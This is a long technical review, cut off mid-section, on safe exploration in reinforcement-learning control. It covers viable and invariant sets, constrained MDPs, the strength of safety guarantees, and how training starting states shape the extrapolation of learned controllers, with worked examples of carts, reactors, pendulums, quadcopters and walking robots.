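# Safe exploration in learning-based control: how training episodes and starting states affect safety

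## Learning a controller in episodes, and what counts as safe

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious damage in the process. It comes up wherever engineers use a computer to improve a controller from experience, in systems such as drones, walking robots, cars and heating systems. Most of the methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the controller to collect more reward. Some of those actions must have outcomes that nobody can yet predict, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. In an Atari game, trying such an action lowers the score at worst. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of open research problems, contrasts this with a robot helicopter that crashes into the ground while exploring.

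A few terms recur throughout the subject. The *state* of a system is everything about its present condition that bears on what happens next. For a cart on a straight track, position and speed are enough. The *action* is whatever the controller can set, such as the force on the brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, use an equation of this form:

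sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time step t, aₜ is the action, and wₜ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. A *controller* is a rule π that maps the current state to an action, so aₜ = π(sₜ). Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this a "policy".

Training is divided into *episodes*, which are runs of limited length. After each episode, a *reset* puts the system back into a starting state. A simulator does this by overwriting a few numbers, so the next episode can begin in any state, even mid-fall. On real hardware, somebody has to carry the robot back, so it can start only where a person can safely put it. The *initial-state distribution* gives the probability that an episode begins in each possible state.

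### One training loop

*SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020) presents a software tool of the same name that learns a controller in episodes. In one of its simulated tasks, two cars approach a junction, and the controller accelerates or brakes one of them. The user sets the mean and variance of the starting state, and the program then runs five episodes of 25 time steps with random actions to collect data. It fits a statistical model of the dynamics to these data (a Gaussian process, which attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction). It uses the model to predict how an episode would go under the current controller, scores the prediction for reward and collision risk, and changes the controller's parameters to improve the score.

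Before running the new controller, the program checks the predicted risk against a limit, which is 5% in this task. If the risk is above the limit, the episode does not take place. Otherwise, the system resets, runs the episode and adds the new data to the model, and the cycle begins again.

In ten repetitions of the whole procedure, each with at most eight episodes, the cars never broke the constraint during training, and the check blocked 1.4 episodes on average. A swimming robot whose joints had to stay below 95 degrees had a risk limit of 20% and broke the constraint an average of 0.4 times per training run. These results are from 2020 and cover small problems, but the order of the steps is still typical.

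The starting states in such a loop are a design choice. For example, Polymenakos and colleagues studied a pendulum that has to swing itself upright. They found the standard range of starting states too wide for their planning method, so they began every episode with the pendulum hanging close to straight down.

### Safe while learning, and safe afterwards

Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for both the optimised controller and the learning that produces it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise ask for safety in both training and deployment. These requirements are separate, since safety during training concerns the states the system enters while the controller is still changing, and safety in deployment concerns what happens once the controller's parameters are fixed and it is run from the starting states of actual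 use.

A controller can crash often in training and be safe at the end. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for emergency braking in simulation. After 50 training steps, the simulated car still drove into the forbidden region. After 10,000 steps, the trajectory they show stayed clear of it. The early collisions did no damage because they were simulated, but the same training on a test track would have caused a series of real crashes while producing the same controller.

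A controller can also be unsafe after training without accidents, which is easier to miss. Suppose a cart can only coast or brake, and every training episode starts 20 metres from a wall at 1 m/s and lasts five seconds. The cart can't get within 15 metres of the wall, whatever the controller does, so training produces no crashes and no information about when to brake. If the finished controller is then used at 4 m/s, 6 metres from the wall, it may well coast into it. Something similar can happen when a human supervisor or an automatic override prevents every accident during training and the operator then removes that protection.

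Stopping the learning removes one danger, because the controller no longer tries things out. But Perkins and Barto (2002) pointed out in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that we may still not know whether the fixed behaviour is safe in every situation, and that for systems with infinitely many states the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in all cases.

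### A cart and a wall

We need a stronger definition of "safe" than "has not crashed", which is roughly what the word has meant so far. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at speed v, is a distance d from it, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². An *unsafe state* is one that the system must never enter. Here, that is any state with d below zero, where the cart has run into the wall.

At full braking, the cart needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 m/s. If it is heading towards the wall at that speed from 3 metres away, a sensor that checks only for contact would detect no problem, but no action can prevent a crash. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart reaches the wall one second later, still moving at 2 m/s.

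A *viable state* is one from which some sequence of actions avoids every unsafe state forever. For this cart, the viable states are those with d ≥ v²/4. The state at 3 metres and 4 m/s is neither unsafe nor viable, and a learning system has to avoid such states too. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that follows another car under a rule that looks only one time step ahead. The car can drive much too fast for a while and still satisfy the rule, but it then reaches a state where every action leads to a collision at the next step.

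Viability depends on the best that any controller could do. A particular controller may do worse:

| Speed and distance | Controller that brakes at 2 m/s² | Controller that brakes at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s, 10 m | stops 6 m short | stops 2 m short |
| 4 m/s, 6 m | stops 2 m short | hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| 4 m/s, 3 m | hits the wall at 2 m/s | hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s |

In the middle row, the state is viable, so the controller caused the crash. The gentle controller is safe only where d ≥ v²/2, a smaller region than the viable one. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines this region for any controller as the set of states from which the controller satisfies the constraints at every future step with probability one. No controller's region can extend beyond the viable states. Yang and colleagues add that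 in reinforcement learning the region typically starts small, because the first controller is more or less random, and grows during training.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller. When the cart brakes fully, d and v²/4 both shrink at v metres per second, so the margin d − v²/4 stays constant until the cart stops. A cart that starts with d ≥ v²/4 therefore keeps that property, which makes the viable set invariant under full braking. The set is not invariant under a controller that coasts, because d then falls while v²/4 stays constant. A system will stay safe forever if it starts inside a set that contains no unsafe state and is invariant under the controller in use.

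Full braking can serve here as a *backup controller*, one that engineers know in advance to be safe from some set of states. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) assume such a controller from the outset in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a simple rule that keeps a car near the centre of its lane, which lets them collect the first data while their model of the car is still poor.

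### Three strengths of claim

A claim that a learned controller is safe can mean different things. Brunke and colleagues sort such claims into three levels, based on whether the method only encourages the controller to satisfy constraints, ensures that it does so with some probability, or ensures that it always does. How each claim treats the starting state matters just as much.

#### A limit on expected cost

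The weakest of the three has the largest literature. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, random dynamics, a reward and an initial-state distribution. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost, and the task becomes to maximise expected reward while expected cost stays within a budget b:

E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ, aₙ)] ≤ b, with s₀ drawn from the initial-state distribution μ

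The expectation averages over both the disturbances and the starting states. As Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the expected total cost of a fixed controller is therefore linear in μ. It is the sum of the expected costs from each starting state, weighted by the probability of starting there.

Suppose there are twenty equally likely starting states, and a run has a cost of 1 if the cart crashes and 0 otherwise. The gentle controller from the table stops in time from nineteen of these states but always crashes from the twentieth, at 4 m/s and 6 metres. Its expected cost is (19 × 0 + 1 × 1)/20 = 0.05, which exactly meets a 5% limit. If the cart is then used where half of all runs start from the twentieth state, the same controller crashes in half of all runs.

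The formulation can favour such a solution. When one budget covers all starts together, the algorithm gains the most reward by using it on the starts where safe behaviour reduces reward the most. This is also why, as Tercan and Ozay explain, a constrained problem generally has no controller that is best for every initial-state distribution, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process does. If the distribution changes, the problem has to be solved again. A controller that took its starting state into account would avoid this, but finding it means solving a separate problem for each start, which is infeasible when there are many.

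Koller and colleagues object that a limit on the expected sum of costs still permits arbitrarily large and frequent violations. With a limit of 5, for instance, five runs in a hundred can each have a cost of 100 if the other ninety-five have none. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses averaging within a single run, where low costs early on can offset high costs later. In its example, a robot has reached a narrow passage near people. The expected cost was within the limit when the robot set out, but the risk from the passage onwards is what matters now, so the paper requires the limit to hold again after every possible history.

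Hao and colleagues trained controllers for a version of the braking problem, using four established constrained methods and their own, and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Controllers from three of the established methods violated the stopping condition from at least one start. The fourth, CPO, was safe from all 15, but its control cost was on average 39% above the best possible. Their own method was also safe from all 15, with a control cost about 1% above the best possible. Fifteen starts are not many, but testing them individually exposed failures that an average might have hidden. On four harder simulated tasks, for which the paper reports averages, the share of episodes with a violation ranged from 0.3% to 4.9% for the new method and from 4.8% to 50% for CPO. Those figures alone do not show whether the remaining violations are spread thinly over all starts or concentrated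 in a few.

#### A high probability of staying safe for a whole run

A stronger claim fixes the starting state s₀ and bounds the chance that anything at all goes wrong afterwards:

Pr[sₜ is safe for every t, starting from s₀] ≥ 1 − δ

Koller and colleagues use a definition of this type that applies to any starting state in a known safe set. They contrast it with the more common requirement that each time step individually be safe with high probability, which is much weaker. If every step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

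It also matters whether the probability of staying safe is defined for a fixed starting state. Some authors take it over random starting states as well, and then a controller that always crashes from one start in twenty counts as safe with δ = 0.05. A reader who sees a claim of "95% safe" has to check which definition it uses.

*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that a limit on expected cost controls the probability of reaching an unsafe state only indirectly, which makes a bound on that probability hard to enforce this way. A constrained Markov decision process can still express such a bound. The safety of a whole run depends on its entire history, not just the present state, so *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds a variable to the state that carries information forward from earlier steps. The problem then becomes a constrained Markov decision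 process. The weakness of the usual expected-cost limit therefore comes from what the cost counts and what it is averaged over.

#### Safety from every state in a set

The strongest claim has no average in it. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, state it for a set S₀ of starting states and a horizon of n steps:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, sₜ is safe

The claim that no start in S₀ leads to an unsafe state within n steps is false if even one start does, however rare that start is. If true, it also implies the weaker claims for the same n steps, because the probability of failure from each start is then zero, and so is the expected number of crashes under any distribution over S₀. For the cart, S₀ has to lie inside the region d ≥ v²/4, because no controller can make the claim true for a state that is not viable.

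König and colleagues also tested whether controllers with good average performance meet this standard. They used CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. The reward counts the steps until failure, so it fully covers the safety requirement. They tried to prove that six controllers with nearly the maximum average reward were safe for 200 steps, but could not prove any of them safe. For one controller, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 from which it failed within the 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed these failures.

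The proofs of König and colleagues require known dynamics and cover only a limited number of steps. On CartPole, the computer ran out of memory in most runs before the proof reached step 200. Koller and colleagues guarantee safety only with high probability, because when all knowledge of the system comes from noisy measurements, nobody can design a controller that is certain to respect the constraints without further assumptions.

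### Early work

More than twenty years ago, Perkins and Barto built safety into the learning process using Lyapunov functions, a tool of control engineering. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, often something like energy, that falls as the system moves. They designed the available actions so that each one lowers this number by at least a fixed amount Δ until the system reaches a target set. If the number starts at L, the system gets there within L/Δ steps, rounded up, and never enters a state with a value above L on the way. This holds however the learning algorithm chooses among the actions, even if it chooses at random. The guarantee therefore covers training, and it also covers the finished controller as long as the restriction on actions stays in place. However, somebody has to find the function first, and the restriction may rule out better behaviour that would also have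 been safe.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel challenged the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. Most exploration algorithms of the time relied on this assumption in their proofs of efficiency, but it fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only exploration policies that could be interrupted at any moment and still leave a way back to the home state with a chosen probability.

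The learner must also be able to choose the way back using what it knows at the time. In one of their examples, the only way home from a certain state is either the upper or the lower route, with equal probability, and the learner does not know which. Entering that state is therefore unsafe, even though a way home exists in both cases. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. They therefore used a stricter condition, which turns the problem into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and accepted that the system might explore less than it safely could. Their method worked on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells.

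*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the topic to a wider audience in 2016. It reported that engineers mostly handled the danger with hand-written rules, such as one that made a helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but according to the paper, probably no one could do so for a system that runs a power grid. It also said that cleverer exploration might be more dangerous than random actions, because consistently following a bad plan can do more harm. One remedy it listed was to let a system explore freely where even the worst action leaves time for a rescue, as with a quadcopter high above the ground. Another was to permit only actions from which a trusted controller could recover. A dive towards the ground is then acceptable if the trusted controller can still pull out of it, which is the same test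 as for a cart with a wall ahead.

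## Why a controller learns only the states its episodes reach

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually judge a controller by running an episode from each training start, adding up the penalties over all the steps and averaging the totals. The controller's behaviour in states that no episode reaches doesn't affect this average. If the cart always starts 20 metres from the wall at 1 m/s and never reaches 4 m/s in training, a controller that brakes hard at 4 m/s gets the same score as one that never brakes at that speed, as long as they otherwise act alike.

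*Policy gradient* methods are a common way to lower such an average. They calculate how a small change in each of the controller's parameters would affect the average cost, adjust all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeat. If many controllers share the lowest cost, the algorithm still ends at one of them. Researchers call its tendency to favour some of these controllers over others its *implicit bias*.

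Controllers that behave identically in training can perform very differently elsewhere. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal controller for a simulated taxi with limited fuel. They then used a program to check every state each network could reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 were certain to complete the task's five jobs, and all 82 behaved identically throughout, so no test on five jobs could have told them apart. When the researchers gave five of these networks seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 100%, 94%, 18%, 0% and 0%, although the optimal controller could finish even ten. The number of completed jobs is part of the state, so the extra jobs took the taxi into states that were not in the training data. These networks learned by imitation, and the change was a longer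 task, not a new starting state.

### A linear test case

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, asked when policy gradient leads to *extrapolation*, meaning good performance from starting states outside those used in training. Benchmark studies had already found that learned controllers often extrapolate poorly. To get exact answers, they used the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state s is a list of D numbers, and it develops as follows:

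sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the matrix B describes the effect of the action. There are no random disturbances. The controller is a matrix K that sets the action to aₜ = K sₜ, so the controlled system follows sₜ₊₁ = (A + BK) sₜ. The aim is to keep the state near zero. An episode with horizon H has this cost:

Σ (sₜᵀ Q sₜ + aₜᵀ R aₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H

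Q sets the price of being away from zero, and R sets the price of control effort.

Earlier theory on this problem typically assumed that effort always costs something and that the training starts cover every direction of the state space. Exactly one controller is then best, and the implicit bias has nothing to decide. Razin and colleagues made three assumptions that leave the choice open:

- Effort is free (R = 0).
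- The actions can push the state in any direction (B is square and invertible).
- The training starts leave at least one direction uncovered. In a system with three state variables, for example, two training starts cover at most a plane.

For most of the analysis, Q is also the identity matrix, so the cost is |s₀|² + |s₁|² + … + |s_H|². The controller cannot change s₀, so it does best by sending the state to zero in one step and keeping it there. A controller has the lowest possible training cost exactly when (A + BK) s₀ = 0 for every training start s₀. This condition fixes K on the training starts and their linear combinations but leaves it free in every perpendicular direction, so infinitely many controllers are equally good in training.

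The assumption that control effort carries no penalty has a practical counterpart in deadbeat control, which aims to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Penalizing effort can remove the ambiguity about which controller is best, but it doesn't always. In one infinite-horizon example with such a penalty, the best controller removes only about 62% of the deviation at each step. The rest moves into new directions until the episode has covered them all, so only one controller is optimal. In a second example with the same penalty, the system never carries the state into new directions, and infinitely many controllers remain optimal.

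Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation in two ways, both using a set of perpendicular unit vectors u that span the directions missing from the training starts. The *optimality measure* is the average of |(A + BK) u|², the squared deviation that remains one step after starting from u. The *cost measure* is the average cost of whole episodes started from the same vectors, minus the lowest possible cost. They divide each measure by its value for a baseline controller that is perfect on the training starts and applies no control in the untrained directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

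### No learning in directions that no episode visits

Their Proposition 1 states that if a direction v is perpendicular to every state visited during training, the controller's action there is zero after any number of updates:

K v = 0

The proof follows from the form of the gradient, which contains a term ending in the row vector sₜᵀ for each visited state sₜ. Because v is perpendicular to every visited state, sₜᵀv = 0, so multiplying any of these terms by v gives zero. An update therefore changes K only in directions that the episodes have visited. Training starts from K = 0, so Kv stays zero.

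If all the visited states are combinations of the training starts, the optimality measure is no better than the baseline's. This happens when A and B are both the identity matrix. An uncontrolled state then stays where it is, and the controller learns to push it only along directions that the training starts already cover. If the training starts leave any direction uncovered, the optimality ratio and the cost ratio are exactly 1 after every update.

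In that system, the untrained deviations do not grow. A small change to the matrix A makes them grow, so the same gap in training becomes dangerous. Suppose a plant has two chemical reactors, and the state lists how many degrees each is from its target temperature. Without correction, both deviations grow by 10% per time step, so A is 1.1 times the identity matrix. The controller can heat or cool each reactor separately, so B is the identity. Every training episode starts at (1, 0), with the first reactor one degree too hot and the second on target.

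The second reactor stays on target in every episode, so by Proposition 1 the controller never learns to cool it. With a small enough learning rate, it does learn to correct the first reactor in a single step, and the training cost reaches its minimum. Now start the finished controller at (0, 1):

| Time step | Deviation after a start at (1, 0) | Deviation after a start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 degree | 1 degree |
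| 1 | 0 | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 degrees |
| 25 | 0 | 10.8 degrees |
| 50 | 0 | 117 degrees |

If a deviation of more than 10 degrees is unsafe, the second reactor becomes unsafe at step 25. The state (0, 1) is viable, since one correct action would have returned the reactor to its target. A million more episodes from (1, 0) would not change the result.

Disturbing both reactors in training is also not enough if they always start with the same error. A controller trained only from (1, 1) learns to respond to the average of the two deviations. The average is zero at (1, −1), so the controller does nothing and both deviations grow. A start at (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The controller removes the first half, but the second half grows to about 59 degrees in each reactor after 50 steps. Training from both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would eliminate this failure.

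The illustration depends on the second reactor staying exactly on target. Random disturbances, or random variation that the learning algorithm adds to the actions, would move it off target in some episodes, and the gradient would then contain information about how to correct the deviation. Many algorithms add variation to the actions for this reason, but methods for safe exploration have to restrict it.

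### A system that carries the episodes everywhere

Proposition 2 covers the other extreme, a "shift" system in which a deviation in the first state variable moves to the second at the next step, then to the third, and so on until it returns to the first. Training uses a single starting state, with a deviation of 1 in the first variable. The first controller does nothing, so its episode passes through every direction in turn.

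Razin and colleagues assume that H is a multiple of D and use a particular learning rate. Policy gradient then reaches the lowest training cost in a single update. Both ratios obey the same bound:

ratio ≤ 4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

With five state variables and a horizon of 5, the bound is 4 × 16/100 = 0.64. With a horizon of 45, it is 4 × 16/2,500, or about 0.026. As the horizon grows without limit, the bound falls to zero and extrapolation becomes perfect.

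The reason longer episodes help is that an action has more influence on the total cost the earlier it comes. With H = 5, the episode visits the first variable with five later costs still to come, the second with four, and the fifth with only one. The update corrects the variables in the same proportions. With H = 45, the deviation goes round nine times, so these differences matter much less:

| Share of a deviation removed in one step | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 | Variable 5 |
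|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 5 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| H = 45 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% |

The formula in the proof gives exact optimality ratios of 0.30 for H = 5 and 0.012 for H = 45, both well under the bound. But 0.30 is an average, and the ratio for the fifth variable alone is 0.64.

After this update, the controller drives the training start to zero immediately. Later episodes from the same start visit no other direction, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The controller learned about the other four variables only from the first episode, when it was still failing, so a longer first episode would have helped.

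Extrapolation also depends on the cost function. If it penalizes only deviations in the first variable, the update gives equal credit to each of the five variables, and the controller extrapolates perfectly even with a finite horizon.

Proposition 2 also rules out the explanation that policy gradient always picks the smallest of the controllers with the lowest training cost. Gradient descent makes a similar choice when it fits a linear model to too little data, where it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. In the control problem, the smallest such controller is the baseline, which does nothing in untrained directions. In the shift system, policy gradient ends at a larger controller, and the additional size lets it handle the unseen starts.

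### Random systems

Few real systems are as convenient as the shift system, so Razin and colleagues also studied systems whose matrix A has entries drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. In these systems, the first D states of an uncontrolled episode cover all D directions with probability one from any nonzero start. An episode can miss a direction only if a certain polynomial in the entries of A equals zero, which has probability zero. The obstacle in Proposition 1 is therefore absent if the episodes are long enough.

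Theorem 1 shows that some extrapolation does follow. For a learning rate η below a certain limit and any horizon above 1, a single update gives:

(expected optimality measure after the update) / (expected optimality measure of the baseline) ≤ 1 − η H(H − 1)/D

The difficult part of the proof is calculating averages of long products in which the same random matrix appears many times. Razin and colleagues match each term of the average to a surface and use the surface's topology to bound the term's size.

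The guaranteed improvement is extremely small. The limit on the learning rate η contains the product 3 × 5 × 7 × … × (4H − 1), which is about 655 million for H = 5. With D = 5 and the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the bound on the ratio is below 1 by only about one part in 65 billion. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability for an individual system, but only if the system has very many state variables. For two-step episodes, one training start and 95% probability, the system needs at least 25,201. Razin and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only the first update, the optimality measure and Gaussian matrices.

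Their experiments suggest that the real effect is much larger. They trained controllers for systems with five state variables and a horizon of 5, repeating each experiment 20 times. The identity system showed no extrapolation, as predicted. The shift system and the random systems showed substantial but imperfect extrapolation. There was often less in the random systems, which the theory does not explain. Increasing the horizon to 8 improved the results. They could not train controllers reliably with horizons much longer than 8, so the excellent figure for H = 45 may be hard to achieve with ordinary training settings.

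Modeling a real plant with a random matrix also makes exploration look easier than it often is. The matrix connects every variable to every other, so a disturbance anywhere soon spreads. Engineers often build systems from parts that barely affect one another, like the two reactors, and an episode in such a system can leave a part undisturbed throughout.

### The pendulum and the quadcopter

Razin and colleagues then tested neural network controllers on two simulated nonlinear systems. The first task was to hold a pendulum upright. They trained the controller from two starting positions, each half a radian (about 29 degrees) to one side of upright, and tested it from five lower positions, including one with the pendulum hanging straight down. After 100 time steps (five seconds), the pendulum was within about 0.04 radians of upright from all five.

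Good performance from the training starts did not guarantee this result. A second network had an additional training objective that encouraged it to bring the pendulum to the hanging position from the five test starts. It did so and still held the pendulum upright from both training starts about as well as the first network.

The second task was to bring a quadcopter to a height of 1 metre and hold it there. The seven training starts were at heights of 0.75 to 1.25 metres, and the five test starts were at 0.5 metres. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation as near-perfect in both tasks, based on the average cost, but their table of final states is more relevant to safety. After one second, three of the five test runs ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and a fourth ended at 0.88 metres. In the fifth, the quadcopter was at 0.5 metres, tilted by about 41 degrees and falling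 at 3.19 m/s. Given the simulation's constants, stopping that fall at full thrust would take about 0.4 metres even if the quadcopter were level. With the ground at height zero, that would leave almost no room to level it first.

The controller performed worse when it started further from the training starts. Another experiment added five lower test starts, at a height of 0.25 metres, and the quadcopter was still falling at 1.4 to 3.1 m/s at the end of every run from them.

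The controllers extrapolated to lower starts because both systems passed through states below their training starts early in training, before the controllers worked well. A network with random initial parameters produces outputs near zero, so in the first episodes the pendulum falls from near the top and swings through the bottom. The quadcopter's motors begin at roughly half speed, which gives about 56% of the thrust needed to hover, so it sinks. The gradient from these episodes trains the controller to recover. This exploration makes the finished controller safer, but on real hardware it would make training dangerous because the quadcopter would fall repeatedly.

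The evidence for this explanation is weaker here than in the linear case. Razin and colleagues did not test starts higher than the training ones, where the explanation would predict worse results. They did test five starts at various horizontal distances, which a falling quadcopter does not visit. The controller brought the quadcopter to within 0.2 metres of the target from all of them, including one 0.75 metres further out than any training start. In one run, however, the quadcopter was still moving at about 3.5 m/s. They take this as a sign that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of visited states.

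Unlike the matrix K, a neural network uses the same parameters to determine the action in many states, so an update based on one state can improve or worsen the action in another that no episode has visited. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls a state reachable if the system can get to it from some training start, and distinguishes generalisation to reachable starts from generalisation to unreachable ones. More exploration can directly supply the missing data for reachable starts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that exploration may also help with unreachable starts, because training on a wider range of states can lead the network to represent unfamiliar states more usefully. However, test starts in the *Explore-Go* setting come from the same distribution as the training starts, so this argument gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a completely different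 kind of start.

More recent theory also supports deliberate exploration. *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (2025) studies a method that first runs a reference controller, possibly a random one, to generate states to learn from. If these states cover the state space well, the method tends to find controllers that perform well from various starting states.

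### How policy-gradient theory measures coverage

So far, coverage has meant only whether the episodes visit a direction. A different branch of theory measures how thin the coverage is. It concerns how long training takes to find a good controller in systems with a finite number of states.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, consider a controller that stores a separate probability for each action in each state. When the algorithm calculates how the expected reward depends on one of these probabilities, the answer is proportional to this product:

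(share of time spent in the state) × (expected future reward after taking the action there)

If the training episodes never enter a state, the first factor is zero and training gives the algorithm no signal to change the action there. This is the same effect as in Proposition 1, but it does not require the system to be linear.

Let μ be the initial-state distribution in training and ρ the initial-state distribution in actual use. Let d*(s) be the share of time that the best possible controller spends in state s when it begins from ρ, with later steps counting for less. The *distribution mismatch coefficient* is:

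D∞ = max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

The coefficient is large if the best controller spends much of its time in a state where training episodes rarely start. If it spends 10% of its time in a state, but each episode has only a 0.1% chance of starting there, the coefficient is at least 100. For the simplest algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the coefficient, so it would be at least 10,000 times as large as with a coefficient of 1. They also prove that algorithms which use only the plain gradient can't avoid this kind of dependence, even if they calculate the gradient exactly.

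The formula divides by μ(s), not by the time that training episodes spend in the state. An episode can include a state because it starts there or because the controller takes the system there. Only the starting state is certain, because the controller is still changing. Starting some episodes in a state therefore guarantees it a minimum share of the episodes' time throughout training.

According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), this type of ratio is finite only if the training distribution gives some probability to every state that matters in use. If the training distribution is uniform, the ratio is at most the number of states. Dividing each of the quadcopter's twelve state variables into 100 levels gives 10²⁴ states, which makes this bound far too large to be useful in practice.

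The natural policy gradient avoids this problem only when its gradients are exact. It rescales each update so that rarely visited states get larger changes. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the best reward, where the discount factor γ sets how much less later rewards count. This bound does not include the coefficient. But a learner has no data from which to calculate gradients for states its episodes never enter. When the gradients are approximate, the coefficient appears in the bound again and multiplies the approximation error.

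The coefficient is also limited as a measure of safety because it covers only states that the best controller visits from the expected starts. An excellent driver rarely lets a car skid, so d*(s) is small for skidding states, and training can neglect them without raising the coefficient much. If a patch of ice then puts the car into a skid, the controller may respond badly even though the coefficient is low.

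*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that the coverage coefficient is always finite if one counts only states that the system can reach from the training starts. The controllers it studies begin by choosing all actions with equal probability and never rule out an action, so every reachable state keeps some chance of a visit. That chance may be tiny, though. If reaching a state takes twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, a controller that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts. The theorem does not apply to states that the system cannot reach from the training starts.

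*Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers tasks of fixed length, in which the best action may depend on how much time is left. Training episodes begin at a random point in the task, which guarantees some coverage of every point whatever the controller does. The bound gets worse in proportion to 1/m, where m is the probability of the least likely starting point. In a task of 50 steps, equal probabilities give a factor of 50. If the least likely step has a probability of 0.1%, the factor is 1,000. Equal probabilities protect best against the worst case, but according to the paper they may not be the best choice for a particular task.

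## Experiments on narrow and wide starting states

Simulated benchmarks for walking robots usually begin every episode in almost the same pose, with the robot upright and its joints near fixed angles. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tested how trained controllers behave when started from other poses. The basic experiment is to train a controller from a narrow range of starting states and run it from a wide range. A fair test also needs a second controller trained from the wide range, because a low score from an unusual pose may only mean that the pose is hard.

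### Robots that had never practised getting up

*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the standard tasks need neural networks. The simplest controller set each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. A second type first passed the readings through a few hundred fixed, random sine functions. The simplest controller performed about as well as published neural networks on most of the six benchmark tasks, and the second type outperformed them on five.

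Despite these scores, the simulated walker fell after a small push and could not get up again, although it walked well if it began upright and close to its normal gait. The swimmer could not turn back if its heading changed. One cause of these failures was the narrow range of starting states. Another was that the benchmarks end an episode early when, for example, a walking robot falls, so the training data contain almost nothing about lying on the ground. Ending the episode at the fall removes the kind of early failure from which Razin and colleagues' quadcopter learned to recover.

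Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore redesigned the tasks. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, and the swimmer began with a random heading. The researchers removed the rules that ended episodes early, adjusted the rewards to suit the new starts, and made some robots heavier or weaker. They then compared training with early endings, training without early endings but from narrow starts, and training from varied starts.

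In the test, all the robots began from the same positions and velocities. The researchers pushed the walker or the hopper for half a second, or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each robot travelled. Training from varied starts produced the best results, even though no training episode had included a push. This makes sense because, after a push, the controller's task is the same as if an episode had just begun in that state.

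Distance travelled is an incomplete measure of safety, though, because a walker that falls, gets up and carries on can still score well. That may be fine for a toy, but if the fall is the unsafe event, the controller has already failed.

### Widening the starts by degrees

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, controlled the width of the starts with a single number, κ. At κ = 0, the starts are narrow. At larger values, each joint begins at a random angle between κ times its lower limit and κ times its upper limit, so at κ = 1 it may begin anywhere in its range. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the rewards:

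| Robot | Width of test starts (κ) | Trained at the same width | Trained from narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 529 | 326 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

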